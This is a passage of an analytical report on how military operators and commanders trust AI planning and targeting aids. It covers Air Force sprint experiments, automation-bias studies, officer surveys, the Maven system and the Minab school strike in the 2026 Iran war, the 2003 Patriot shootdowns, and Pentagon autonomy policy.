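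The transparent display increased workload and did not significantly raise trust. Aviators with the plainer display understood the situation better. Aviators who could choose when to hand over a task kept a better understanding of the situation, relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching it needlessly. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations on demand. However, their aviators were handing over tasks rather than judging plans, so a battle manager may need more explanation than they did.

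### Stated trust and actual use

The same laboratory tested whether pilots who say they trust automation use it more. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley gave 17 Army aviators, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, four tasks to do at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could switch on automation for any task. The automation was 70 percent reliable in half of the five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in the others.

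Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability, so their use was not calibrated to how reliable it was. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes is a short time to notice the difference between 70 and 90 percent reliability. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an operator's confidence rating as a measure of reliance.

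Every ten percentage points of extra automation use improved performance by about one point, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. They may have kept watching the automation while it worked.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with about 220 dermatologists, found that trust predicted reliance but explained only 5.8 percent of the variation. Doctors with more trust made better use of right advice but were worse at resisting wrong advice. Raising trust across the board therefore leads doctors to reject less right advice and accept more wrong advice. This is worthwhile when wrong advice is rare or does little harm, but not when L is nine times G and the tool is right 70 percent of the time.

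Other studies measure only what people say. For example, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at two US war colleges which features of an AI system would make them trust it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a way to link stated trust to acceptance of advice. Users state their trust after each problem, and the researchers then see whether they accept the next recommendation. The Air Force could do this in a sprint by adding one question per tasking.

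Even well-calibrated use of an aid doesn't guarantee better results. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that participants in an undersea threat detection task used automatic target cues reasonably well. But during their most alert hours, they detected and classified threats no better with the cues than without them. The cues may have helped more when people were tired, since detection with them did not get worse with fatigue. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for night-shift crews.

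### Time pressure, delays and long lists

The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that scarcity and time pressure make people rely more on AI, and that people may rely on a system without trusting it. Ranes and colleagues found a similar pattern of reliance, with aviators more likely to follow a prompt to switch on automation when their workload was high.

Accepting more advice under time pressure does little harm when 97 percent of a tool's plans are sound, but it can do a great deal of harm when only 70 percent are. If a checker using the 70 percent tool normally catches four-fifths of the faulty plans, 92 percent of the accepted plans are sound, just above the 90 percent threshold. If time pressure means the checker catches only half of the faulty plans, 82 percent of the accepted plans are sound, and the commander would be better off doing nothing, provided that waiting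 is harmless.

Forcing a crew to wait before accepting a plan can help only if the crew has something to check. In the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so more time with the picture would not have revealed the answer. A battle manager with no weather report is in the same position. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier research found that the most effective measures make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. A delay might do this if the crew had to look up the forecast before the approval button became active.

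The cadets and civilians also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them less likely to follow it blindly. In a sprint, the software can produce its list before the crew has thought about the problem. If battle managers first made a quick plan of their own, they would judge the problem somewhat more independently, but this would use up much of the time the software saves.

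The aircraft task also differed from the sprints in having only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected "hostile" knew the alternative was "friendly". A battle manager who rejects the first of 300 strike plans still has 299 to consider, and the next may have the same fault. Rejecting advice therefore takes much more work in the sprints, and people there may accept wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

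PsyPost reports that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory has studied the "pull-down effect" in drone swarms, in which one unreliable part lowers trust in all the others. If this happened in a workflow of linked tools like MASH, a weak matching tool could lead crews to reject good output from the planning tool. A shared screen that doesn't show which tool caused an error would probably make the effect worse.

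### From volunteers to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample because they saw no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. In their later study with Samotin, however, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Online samples may therefore overstate automation bias in military crews and understate how much AI would help them.

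Cadets also differ from battle managers. They volunteered for a survey of about 12 minutes that earned a little course credit, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They worked alone, whereas members of an air battle crew can question one another's decisions. A crew also works for hours, with other taskings waiting and a commander who wants an answer.

How well the results carry over probably depends more on the problem than on whether the person is in the military. An experienced battle manager who plans a strike with familiar aircraft knows much more than any student and should catch many of the software's faults. The same person working with an unfamiliar satellite or Navy jammer, as in DASH 3, may be closer to the civilians who got half of the practice rounds right. In that situation, following the software is often sensible, but it is also the hardest choice to check.

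The weak connection between stated trust and use is the safer result to apply to the sprints, because it appeared among experienced aviators and doctors as well as in theory. The error rates are much harder to apply. For example, the cadets' 8.3 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often a tired crew would accept faulty plans from a list of 300.

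## What operators and commanders say about trusting the tools

Battle managers who used the tools in the sprints mostly came to value them as a source of drafts. The Air Force has not published similar testimony from commanders, who would have to approve the finished plans. Surveys of senior officers are only a partial substitute, because they covered AI weapons more than planning software.

### Battle managers

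First Lt. Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH 3 sceptical of the tools because planning a battle is so "difficult and nuanced". Nguyen told Henley that they were easy to use and saved time, and that getting "about 80% solutions" from them had increased Nguyen's trust. Nguyen used the plans as drafts, and a draft that is 80% right is a great help to someone who can spot the errors. A commander who receives the finished plan needs a different kind of trust, namely that the staff has found and fixed those errors.

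In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings. DefenseScoop, which interviewed Senior Airman Besner Carranza, reports that the reasons gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. A good reason can also help a battle manager correct a ranking. In the missile launcher case, a tool might show that it ranks fighter pair A above the bomber because the fighters strike 20 minutes sooner. A battle manager who knows that the commander cares more about the crews' safety than about 20 minutes can then reverse the order.

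Capt. Steven Mohan saw errors and unrecognised messages but was fairly positive overall. He said the tools improved steadily from the first demonstration to the final runs, as airmen taught the vendors "to speak the language". An unrecognised message is one of the less dangerous faults, since a crew can usually see that a tasking has gone unanswered.

Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger valued the tools for suggesting effectors "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of", but those are the recommendations a crew is least able to check.

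All four judged the software mainly by how well it helped them work. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, this is one of several ways to define trustworthy AI. If operators set the standard, a tool counts as trustworthy once they adopt it, and developers should invest in good interfaces and repeated field tests. The article calls this arguably the only version of trust that matters in combat. A crew may adopt planning software without ever seeing its subtle errors, so the argument is weaker there than for a radio or a rifle, whose failures the user notices at once.

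### The claim that trust rose

Henley writes that "trust in AI steadily increased" during DASH 3, but gives no scale, score or number of operators, and quotes only Nguyen about this. The organisers of the first sprint had planned to record operators' confidence, so the Air Force may well have figures for DASH 3 too, but it hasn't published any.

Even a precise trust score is hard to interpret without knowing the tool's validity at the time. Suppose operators' average trust rose from two to four on a five-point scale over the two weeks. The increase would be justified if the tool's validity had risen from 50 to 90 percent, but would reflect only familiarity if validity had stayed at 50 percent. The developers were improving their code throughout, so the operators probably had some good reasons to trust the tools more, though familiarity may also have contributed.

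The operators may also have felt some pressure to be positive. Lushenko warns that people in the military may take up AI because their leaders and colleagues expect it. Operators in the sprints gave their opinions under their own names, to the Air Force's press office or to a reporter at an Air Force event. Anonymous questionnaires would be better evidence of what they thought.

### Serving and retired generals

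Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave two reasons for keeping a person involved. One was to catch plans that wouldn't work, such as those that used infrared weapons in cloudy conditions. The other, which he gave to The War Zone, was that at some point a person has to decide "this is the right thing to do". The second reason would still apply if every plan were tactically sound, because a commander can have good reasons not to carry out a sound plan.

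Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, was more concerned with whether people can judge the output at all. In *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's report from the September 2025 conference, he recommended narrow uses because people then still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. He described a "sweet point" that depends on how complex the problem is, how well people can connect the inputs to the outputs, and how far they trust the model.

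Ranking five effectors for one launcher seems to pass Cropsey's test, since a battle manager can compare their ranges and warheads on a single screen, but a twelve-aircraft plan that software picked from thousands of options may not pass. The test therefore suits the separate tools of 2025 better than the linked tools in MASH, unless the crew can inspect what each tool passes to the next.

Sweeney (2025) makes a similar case in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* for giving software simple but tiring work. In one example, four aircraft are protecting a valuable asset when their tanker moves. Two must always stay, so the crews need to work out how much fuel each pair must still have when it departs for the tanker. The sums are simple, but a busy pilot may settle for a rough guess. Sweeney also recommends trying new tools first where mistakes matter little, rather than, for example, using a new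 fuel planner for the first time while crossing an ocean.

However, Sweeney also argues that people can handle less complexity when they are busy, while software does not have this limitation. The Air Force will therefore be most tempted to use AI on problems that overwhelm a crew, which are also the ones where the crew is least able to judge the answer. The tanker example avoids this difficulty because its answer is much easier to check than to find. A pilot only has to confirm that two aircraft always stay and that nobody runs out of fuel. Tools whose answers are this easy to check are probably the best to introduce first.

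In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, supports using AI to help select targets because American forces used to collect far more information than their analysts could process. His support for software that sorts information doesn't necessarily extend to software that proposes a whole plan. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, the main attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the same outlet that AI may support a strike decision but should not control it.

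### Surveys of senior officers

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the military will draw its future generals and admirals. Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses. The officers were a convenience sample, made up of people the researcher could reach, and do not represent the whole military.

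Each officer imagined a large war in which US Army forces use "a new AI-enabled military technology" against an equally strong enemy. The officer then read nine versions of this scenario, in which a program randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, and how many civilians died. After each version, the officer rated the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures each feature's average effect on trust while the others vary.

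Lushenko reports the averages on a scale from zero to one. The table shows some of them converted back to the original scale, where 3 is neutral.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust, 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum precision | 3.8 |
| Moderate precision, the lowest level offered | 3.4 |
| Control shared by people and machine | 3.7 |
| Full autonomy | 3.4 |
| Use for collecting intelligence | 3.7 |
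| High contribution to the mission | 3.7 |
| International regulation | 3.7 |
| US regulation | 3.6 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 2.9 |

Of these features, only the highest number of civilian deaths brought the average below neutral. Some written comments were much more sceptical. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI is a big part of the future. The officers also trusted technology with shared control more than manually operated technology. This is encouraging for the sprints, where software proposes and a person chooses.

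Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenario fits weapons and sensors better. The technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, and its uses included strikes, intelligence collection and relaying communications. The officers also knew the outcome, including the number of civilian deaths, before they gave their rating, whereas a commander approving a plan does not. The experiment therefore shows which outcomes officers want from AI, but not when they would act on its advice.

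*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another survey, also from October 2023, that is closer to the sprints. Four groups of officers read about AI that made tactical or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight, and a fifth group read about AI without these details. Compared with the fifth group, trust in strategic AI was 10.5 percent lower with human oversight and 18.8 percent lower with machine oversight.

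The officers also supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences, because senior leaders see faster targeting as the key to winning. If so, a general who publicly backs the sprints may still hesitate to act on a tool's plan.

Age or rank may also affect trust. In November 2023, Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to use less accurate technology when it contributed most to the mission. A young crew might forward plans that an older commander doubts, but this is only a guess, because the cadets had less experience than the lieutenants and captains in the sprints.

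A general trust score can miss large differences between groups, as the West Point survey from May 2025 shows. Cadets averaged 0.61 and young civilians 0.59 on an overall trust index from zero to one, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The groups also differed when Kahn and colleagues asked whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the civilians those who agreed were ahead by about 27.

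### From battle managers to commanders

The operators reporters quoted about using the tools ranged in rank from senior airman to captain. Claude and Cropsey are generals, but they spoke as programme leaders. The war college officers are closer to senior command, but they were rating hypothetical technology. Nobody has published an account in which a person with authority to approve an action decides on a plan that one of these tools generated.

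A commander's trust could still come from the staff's. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", after watching others use it, so a commander may accept a plan because an experienced battle manager does. This works badly if the battle manager was too busy to check the fuel, the weapons and the clinic. The commander might see the same briefing slide whether or not the plan was checked, so the slide should state which parts the staff checked by hand.

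The Air Force could study commanders' trust quite easily by adding colonels or generals to a sprint. The organisers would give them plans from crews with and without tools, including some plans with deliberate faults, and record which plans they approved and what they asked first. If the officers approved most of the sound plans and few of the faulty ones, that would be much stronger evidence than any statement of confidence.

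Simulated commanders wouldn't be an adequate substitute for real ones. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, suggesting that wargame AI be given "personas of commanders and operators". To behave realistically, such a persona would need data on how real commanders respond to AI advice, and no such data from the sprints has been published.

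### AI agents

By September 2026, the discussion had moved on to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal by themselves. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine (the military's written guidance on how to fight), training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents.

The missile launcher case shows why doctrine, training and permissions might each matter. A planning tool proposes a tanker for the fighters, whereas an agent might book it. Doctrine would have to settle who gets the tanker if another crew also needs it. Training would teach crews to notice and undo a bad booking, and permissions would set which bookings the agent may make alone. An agent needs more trust than a planning tool because its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them.

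At the Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, spoke about defending against drones when crews have only seconds to react. He thinks airmen will "push that button" once they know that a weapon works, does little damage nearby and saves scarce interceptors (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). He would eventually like people to start the process and then leave it to the machine.

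Hiatt has a commercial interest, but the argument makes sense for anti-drone weapons because crews quickly see whether the weapon has stopped a drone. After a few hundred attempts, they know how reliable it is. A commander who approves a day's air plan may never find out whether a rejected plan would have done better, so trust in planning tools can't grow in the same way.

### Which doubts better tools would remove

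Some doubts about AI advice come from the software's performance, while others come from the people around it and the enemy. Poor data is one of the easier problems to solve, although Cropsey described incompatible data formats as among the hardest. Maj. Gen. Michele Edmondson, a senior communications and cyber officer, told the 2025 conference that the Air Force struggles with "data integrity" and with combining data from different sources. Better data would remove this doubt, but a better planning algorithm alone would not.

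Better performance makes hidden errors rarer, but it can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool improves from 97 to 99 percent validity, but its crew relaxes and catches 40 percent of the faulty plans instead of 80. The number of faulty plans that get past the crew stays at 0.6 per hundred (3 × 0.2 before the improvement and 1 × 0.6 after).

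Opaque reasoning matters less when a task repeats often. If a tool has matched bombs to ten thousand similar targets with very few mistakes, a commander may not need to know how it works. A plan for the first night of a war has no such record, so the commander has to rely more on the reasons for it. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that the military should focus less on the model's reliability and more on its "cognitive fit" with the people who use it. That seems right for unusual plans, though fit can't make up for advice that is often wrong.

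Responsibility for the outcome is harder to address. In Lushenko's survey, one officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Kahn and colleagues add that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. A commander who is unsure about an AI plan may therefore feel safer waiting, even when that is worse for the force.

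Blame can also lead a commander to choose the worse of two plans. Suppose a sound plan gains the commander one point and a faulty one loses one, but approving a faulty AI plan loses another eight points in blame, while approving a faulty staff plan does not. The staff's plans, at 48 percent validity, average about zero (0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04). The plans of a tool with 70 percent validity average −2 (0.70 − 0.30 × 9), so the commander picks the staff's plan. Without the blame, the tool's plans would average 0.4 and the commander would pick those.

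In this example, the commander prefers the tool only once its validity reaches about 90 percent. Better performance can outweigh the fear of blame without removing it. The Air Force could reduce that fear more directly by judging commanders on whether they checked the plan reasonably, regardless of whether a person or the tool wrote it.

Lack of practice is a problem even with an excellent tool. The War Zone reported in 2025 that fewer than 2 percent of the Pentagon's three million personnel used AI in their work, though the share has presumably risen since. In May 2026, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sgt. Wolfe, promised training to bring every airman to a basic level of AI literacy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall calls simulations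 and exercises the key to operators' trust in drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The same is probably true of planning tools, provided that the exercises include some bad advice, because crews who have only seen a tool succeed won't know what its failures look like.

An enemy can deliberately create situations in which a tool fails. One officer in Lushenko's survey worried that China, if it had adopted the same technology, might also have developed ways to counter it. On average, though, the officers' trust did not depend on which other countries had the technology.

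The worry seems justified all the same. Suppose an enemy plants decoys in 10 of every 100 taskings and the tool gets all 10 wrong. If 97 percent of its answers to the other taskings are valid, its overall validity would be about 87 percent. Raising the 97 to 99 percent would increase the total to only 89. Developers could raise it more by getting the tool to recognise decoys, and they could practise this against a team assigned to fool it. The enemy can then invent a different decoy, so a commander would need to know how recently the tool had been tested against such a team.

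## Decision aids in real operations

Experience in war confirms that decision aids save time and that people under pressure adopt them quickly. It is much less clear whether they improve decisions, because the military publishes little about errors and nobody knows what would have happened without the software. The best-documented cases come from the 2026 air war against Iran and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missile crews trusted their automation too much.

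### Threat warnings for aircraft over Iran

The United States and Israel began their air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day of the American operation, Epic Fury, crews of MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft faced Iranian threats that American intelligence knew about but could not quickly pass on. The information was Top Secret, and somebody had to convert it to the lower Secret level before a crew could see it.

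Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the solution to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May, Air Force Times reported in *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026). People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get such intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. A small team of specialists used AI "bots" to do it in two or three seconds. A drone flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning sent the old way could easily arrive after the drone had reached the missile battery.

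Conley said the team put people "on the loop", meaning that they watched the process and could step in but did not handle every item. The tool delivered information, and the crew decided whether to turn. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the tool recommended actions.

That probably made it easier to adopt, because acting on a false warning does little harm. If a crew loses one point for a needless detour and 100 for flying into a real missile, it should turn whenever the chance that the threat is real is above about 1 percent (1 ÷ 101). The threshold for the strike near the clinic was 90 percent.

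Conley said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days and mentioned supporting data, but the command has not published the data. Even with full access, it would be hard to establish how many aircraft the tool saved, because that depends on how many would otherwise have been hit. For example, if crews turned away from threats on 200 flights, the tool saved two aircraft if Iranian missiles would have hit 1% of those flights, and 20 if they would have hit 10%. Iran reportedly still destroyed about 24 Reapers, and losses without the tool might have been much worse or about the same.

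The bots' error rate is also unknown. They could pass on something that exposes a secret source or leave out a missile site. Leaving out a site could lead a crew into an error of omission, if the crew takes no warning to mean that the route is safe.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, resembles the sprint tools much more closely. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used software to search drone video for possible targets.

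CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system is used to plan and order a strike. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person checks the label. The system then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The ranking step is almost the same decision as "match effectors" in DASH 2.

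Maven also did some of the same work as the decision aids in DASH 3. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven generated courses of action in Iran that covered the direction of attack and the munitions.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces around the world, use the system. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and the Pentagon is extending it to supply and budgets. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS extrapolated the often-quoted figure of 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

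Use rose sharply during the war. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reports that classified use grew by 89 percent from one month to the next, and that the system processed about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) on one day. The figures are good evidence that staffs wanted the software, but they don't measure whether its answers were correct.

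American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as CSIS thinks was possible before Maven, and 13,000 in 38 days. The first day's rate averaged one target every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to consider each one, since several staffs can work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. But the longer a target stays on a list, the more likely it is that something at the site has changed.

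The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET put the Corps' team at 20 people and the 2003 team at 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war, and satellites and networks improved greatly after 2003. CSIS also quotes an assessment that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, so the 2,000 may include supporting staff who weren't counted in the 20. Even so, a staff reduction of half or more seems very likely.

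CSET's researchers also looked at ammunition supply and the daily planning of air missions. They concluded that the main obstacle to using AI in these areas was access to data, much of which is kept in slides and in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself. The winning company in DASH 3 had to solve the same problem before its planning software could do well.

Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but the drop suggests that weather was a problem for AI in the field as well as in DASH 2.

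The language model inside Maven may change too. CSIS reports that the system relied on Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Even if one model had a good record, its replacement might make different recommendations, so the Pentagon would have to test the system again.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the war effort at US Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Stanley told a conference in May that a human analyses each situation and applies "context, and legal intent". Neither said how long people spend reviewing a recommendation or how often they reject one.

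### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious known error of the war happened on its first day, when American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood next to an Iranian base and had once been part of it.

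Accounts conflict on AI's part in the mistaken strike on an Iranian school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes a September Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired Gen. David Petraeus told a conference in October that a human probably made the final decision.

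Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The public therefore has no official finding on whether Maven made an error at Minab or how closely anyone checked its output.

The competing accounts could all be partly right, since a person can approve a target that software recommended based on an old record. Whether the reviewer could have noticed the record's age matters more for the design of such tools. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed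 changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems were not connected.

This is close to the invented case in which linked tools share a database that is missing the clinic. A second source would help, as would a rule that the software may not rank a target until someone has confirmed it with recent images.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The investigations into the Patriot shootdowns are more complete. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise the launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

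In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the trouble to the origins of the system's automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. The Army's first guidance therefore ruled out automatic mode. After crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it while cutting training and staffing the batteries with less experienced crews.

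On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The object was a British Tornado returning from a mission. The system sent it an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and got no answer. The crew fired and killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

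Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

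The check failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. An approval button on a planning tool could have the same flaw if a battle manager thinks the button sends a plan for review when it actually authorizes the software to book the aircraft.

The official findings differ in emphasis. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, the device that answers identification requests. The British inquiry treated that failure as one of several causes, and Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, also lists the software's wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the identification system performed badly, the batteries were poorly connected to other radars, and the largely automatic operation did not suit the war. It also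 found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas and probably stopped every one. Coalition air traffic made the job difficult, with 41,000 sorties in the same skies, over 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot mistakenly shot down aircraft on two of those sorties, an error rate of about 0.005 percent, but the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements.

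The table shows how quickly false alarms can outnumber real ones in these conditions. It assumes that the system recognises all nine missiles.

| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

A system that correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft would therefore still be wrong in four out of five alarms. A crew told only the 99.9 percent figure would have good reason to trust an alarm and fire.

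After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but, according to Hawley, effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the order.

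The Army later added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the software's classifications. The Defense Science Board had also recommended new software and displays that would give operators more control. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the changes were far from enough. He said that training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors recurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley is not a neutral judge of automatic mode, having warned the Army about it in 1992, but the board reached a similar view of the crews' training.

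### Field reports beside the sprints

Accident investigators can find causes that nobody designing a sprint would think to test, such as the double meaning of "ready". Reports from the field also show how people act in real danger, which no laboratory can reproduce. Conley's team went ahead without waiting for a formal programme, and staffs across the Pentagon turned to Maven when their workload rose.

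Field reports, however, lack a comparison group. The special operations tool was in use from the first day of the war, so there is no earlier period without it to compare. If some squadrons received it a few weeks after others, the Air Force could compare their losses per flight over similar areas. Deliberately withholding the tool from crews in danger would be hard to justify, but software often reaches units at different times anyway.

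The public record also leaves out ordinary errors. Generals tell Congress about successes, and a destroyed school or aircraft is hard to hide, but a bad recommendation that an officer caught or a bomb wasted on an empty shed rarely becomes public. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of Maven's work in Iran, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an error rate from the public record.

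Evidence from the field and the sprints agrees most clearly on speed, but the war also exposed limits that a sprint doesn't reach. Stanley said the war had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions supply. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Having thirty times as many strike options is of little use to a commander who lacks missiles or targets worth hitting.

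The sprints differ from real operations in how often crews should take no action. As far as the published accounts show, the sprint crews received genuine taskings and had to find good answers. Patriot crews mostly saw friendly aircraft, and Maven's users look at a country full of civilian buildings. A tool could produce sound plans for 97 percent of genuine targets and still be dangerous if it often mistook schools for targets. The sprints could test for this by including taskings where the right answer is to do nothing.

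Assessors scored the plans in DASH 3, but in real operations the military may never find out whether a recommendation was right. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm who also briefed the Patriot panel, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a human or a machine decides.

The two also differ on when a tool is ready. Col. John Ohlund said after DASH 3 that none of the companies' tools was fit for operational use. About five months later, a small team began using its bots on the first day of a war, and Maven was already ranking weapons for real strikes. That haste was probably justified for a warning, when little is lost by heeding it. The same haste could put a planning tool into service before anyone has measured how often its plans are wrong.

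## Which decisions require a human

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every strike, and it probably does not apply to software that only recommends one. Commanders therefore have to decide for themselves where they need a person, which depends on whether that person is meant to provide legal authority, catch mistakes or take moral responsibility.

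### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find candidates, track them and choose when to fire. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it is autonomous, even if it is supervised, meaning that an operator can watch and override it. The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" roughly correspond to semi-autonomous and supervised autonomous weapons, respectively.

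An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole type of tank. In the missile launcher case, a weapon would be semi-autonomous if it attacked the one launcher an operator picked out, but autonomous if it were sent to destroy any launcher of that model along the coast.

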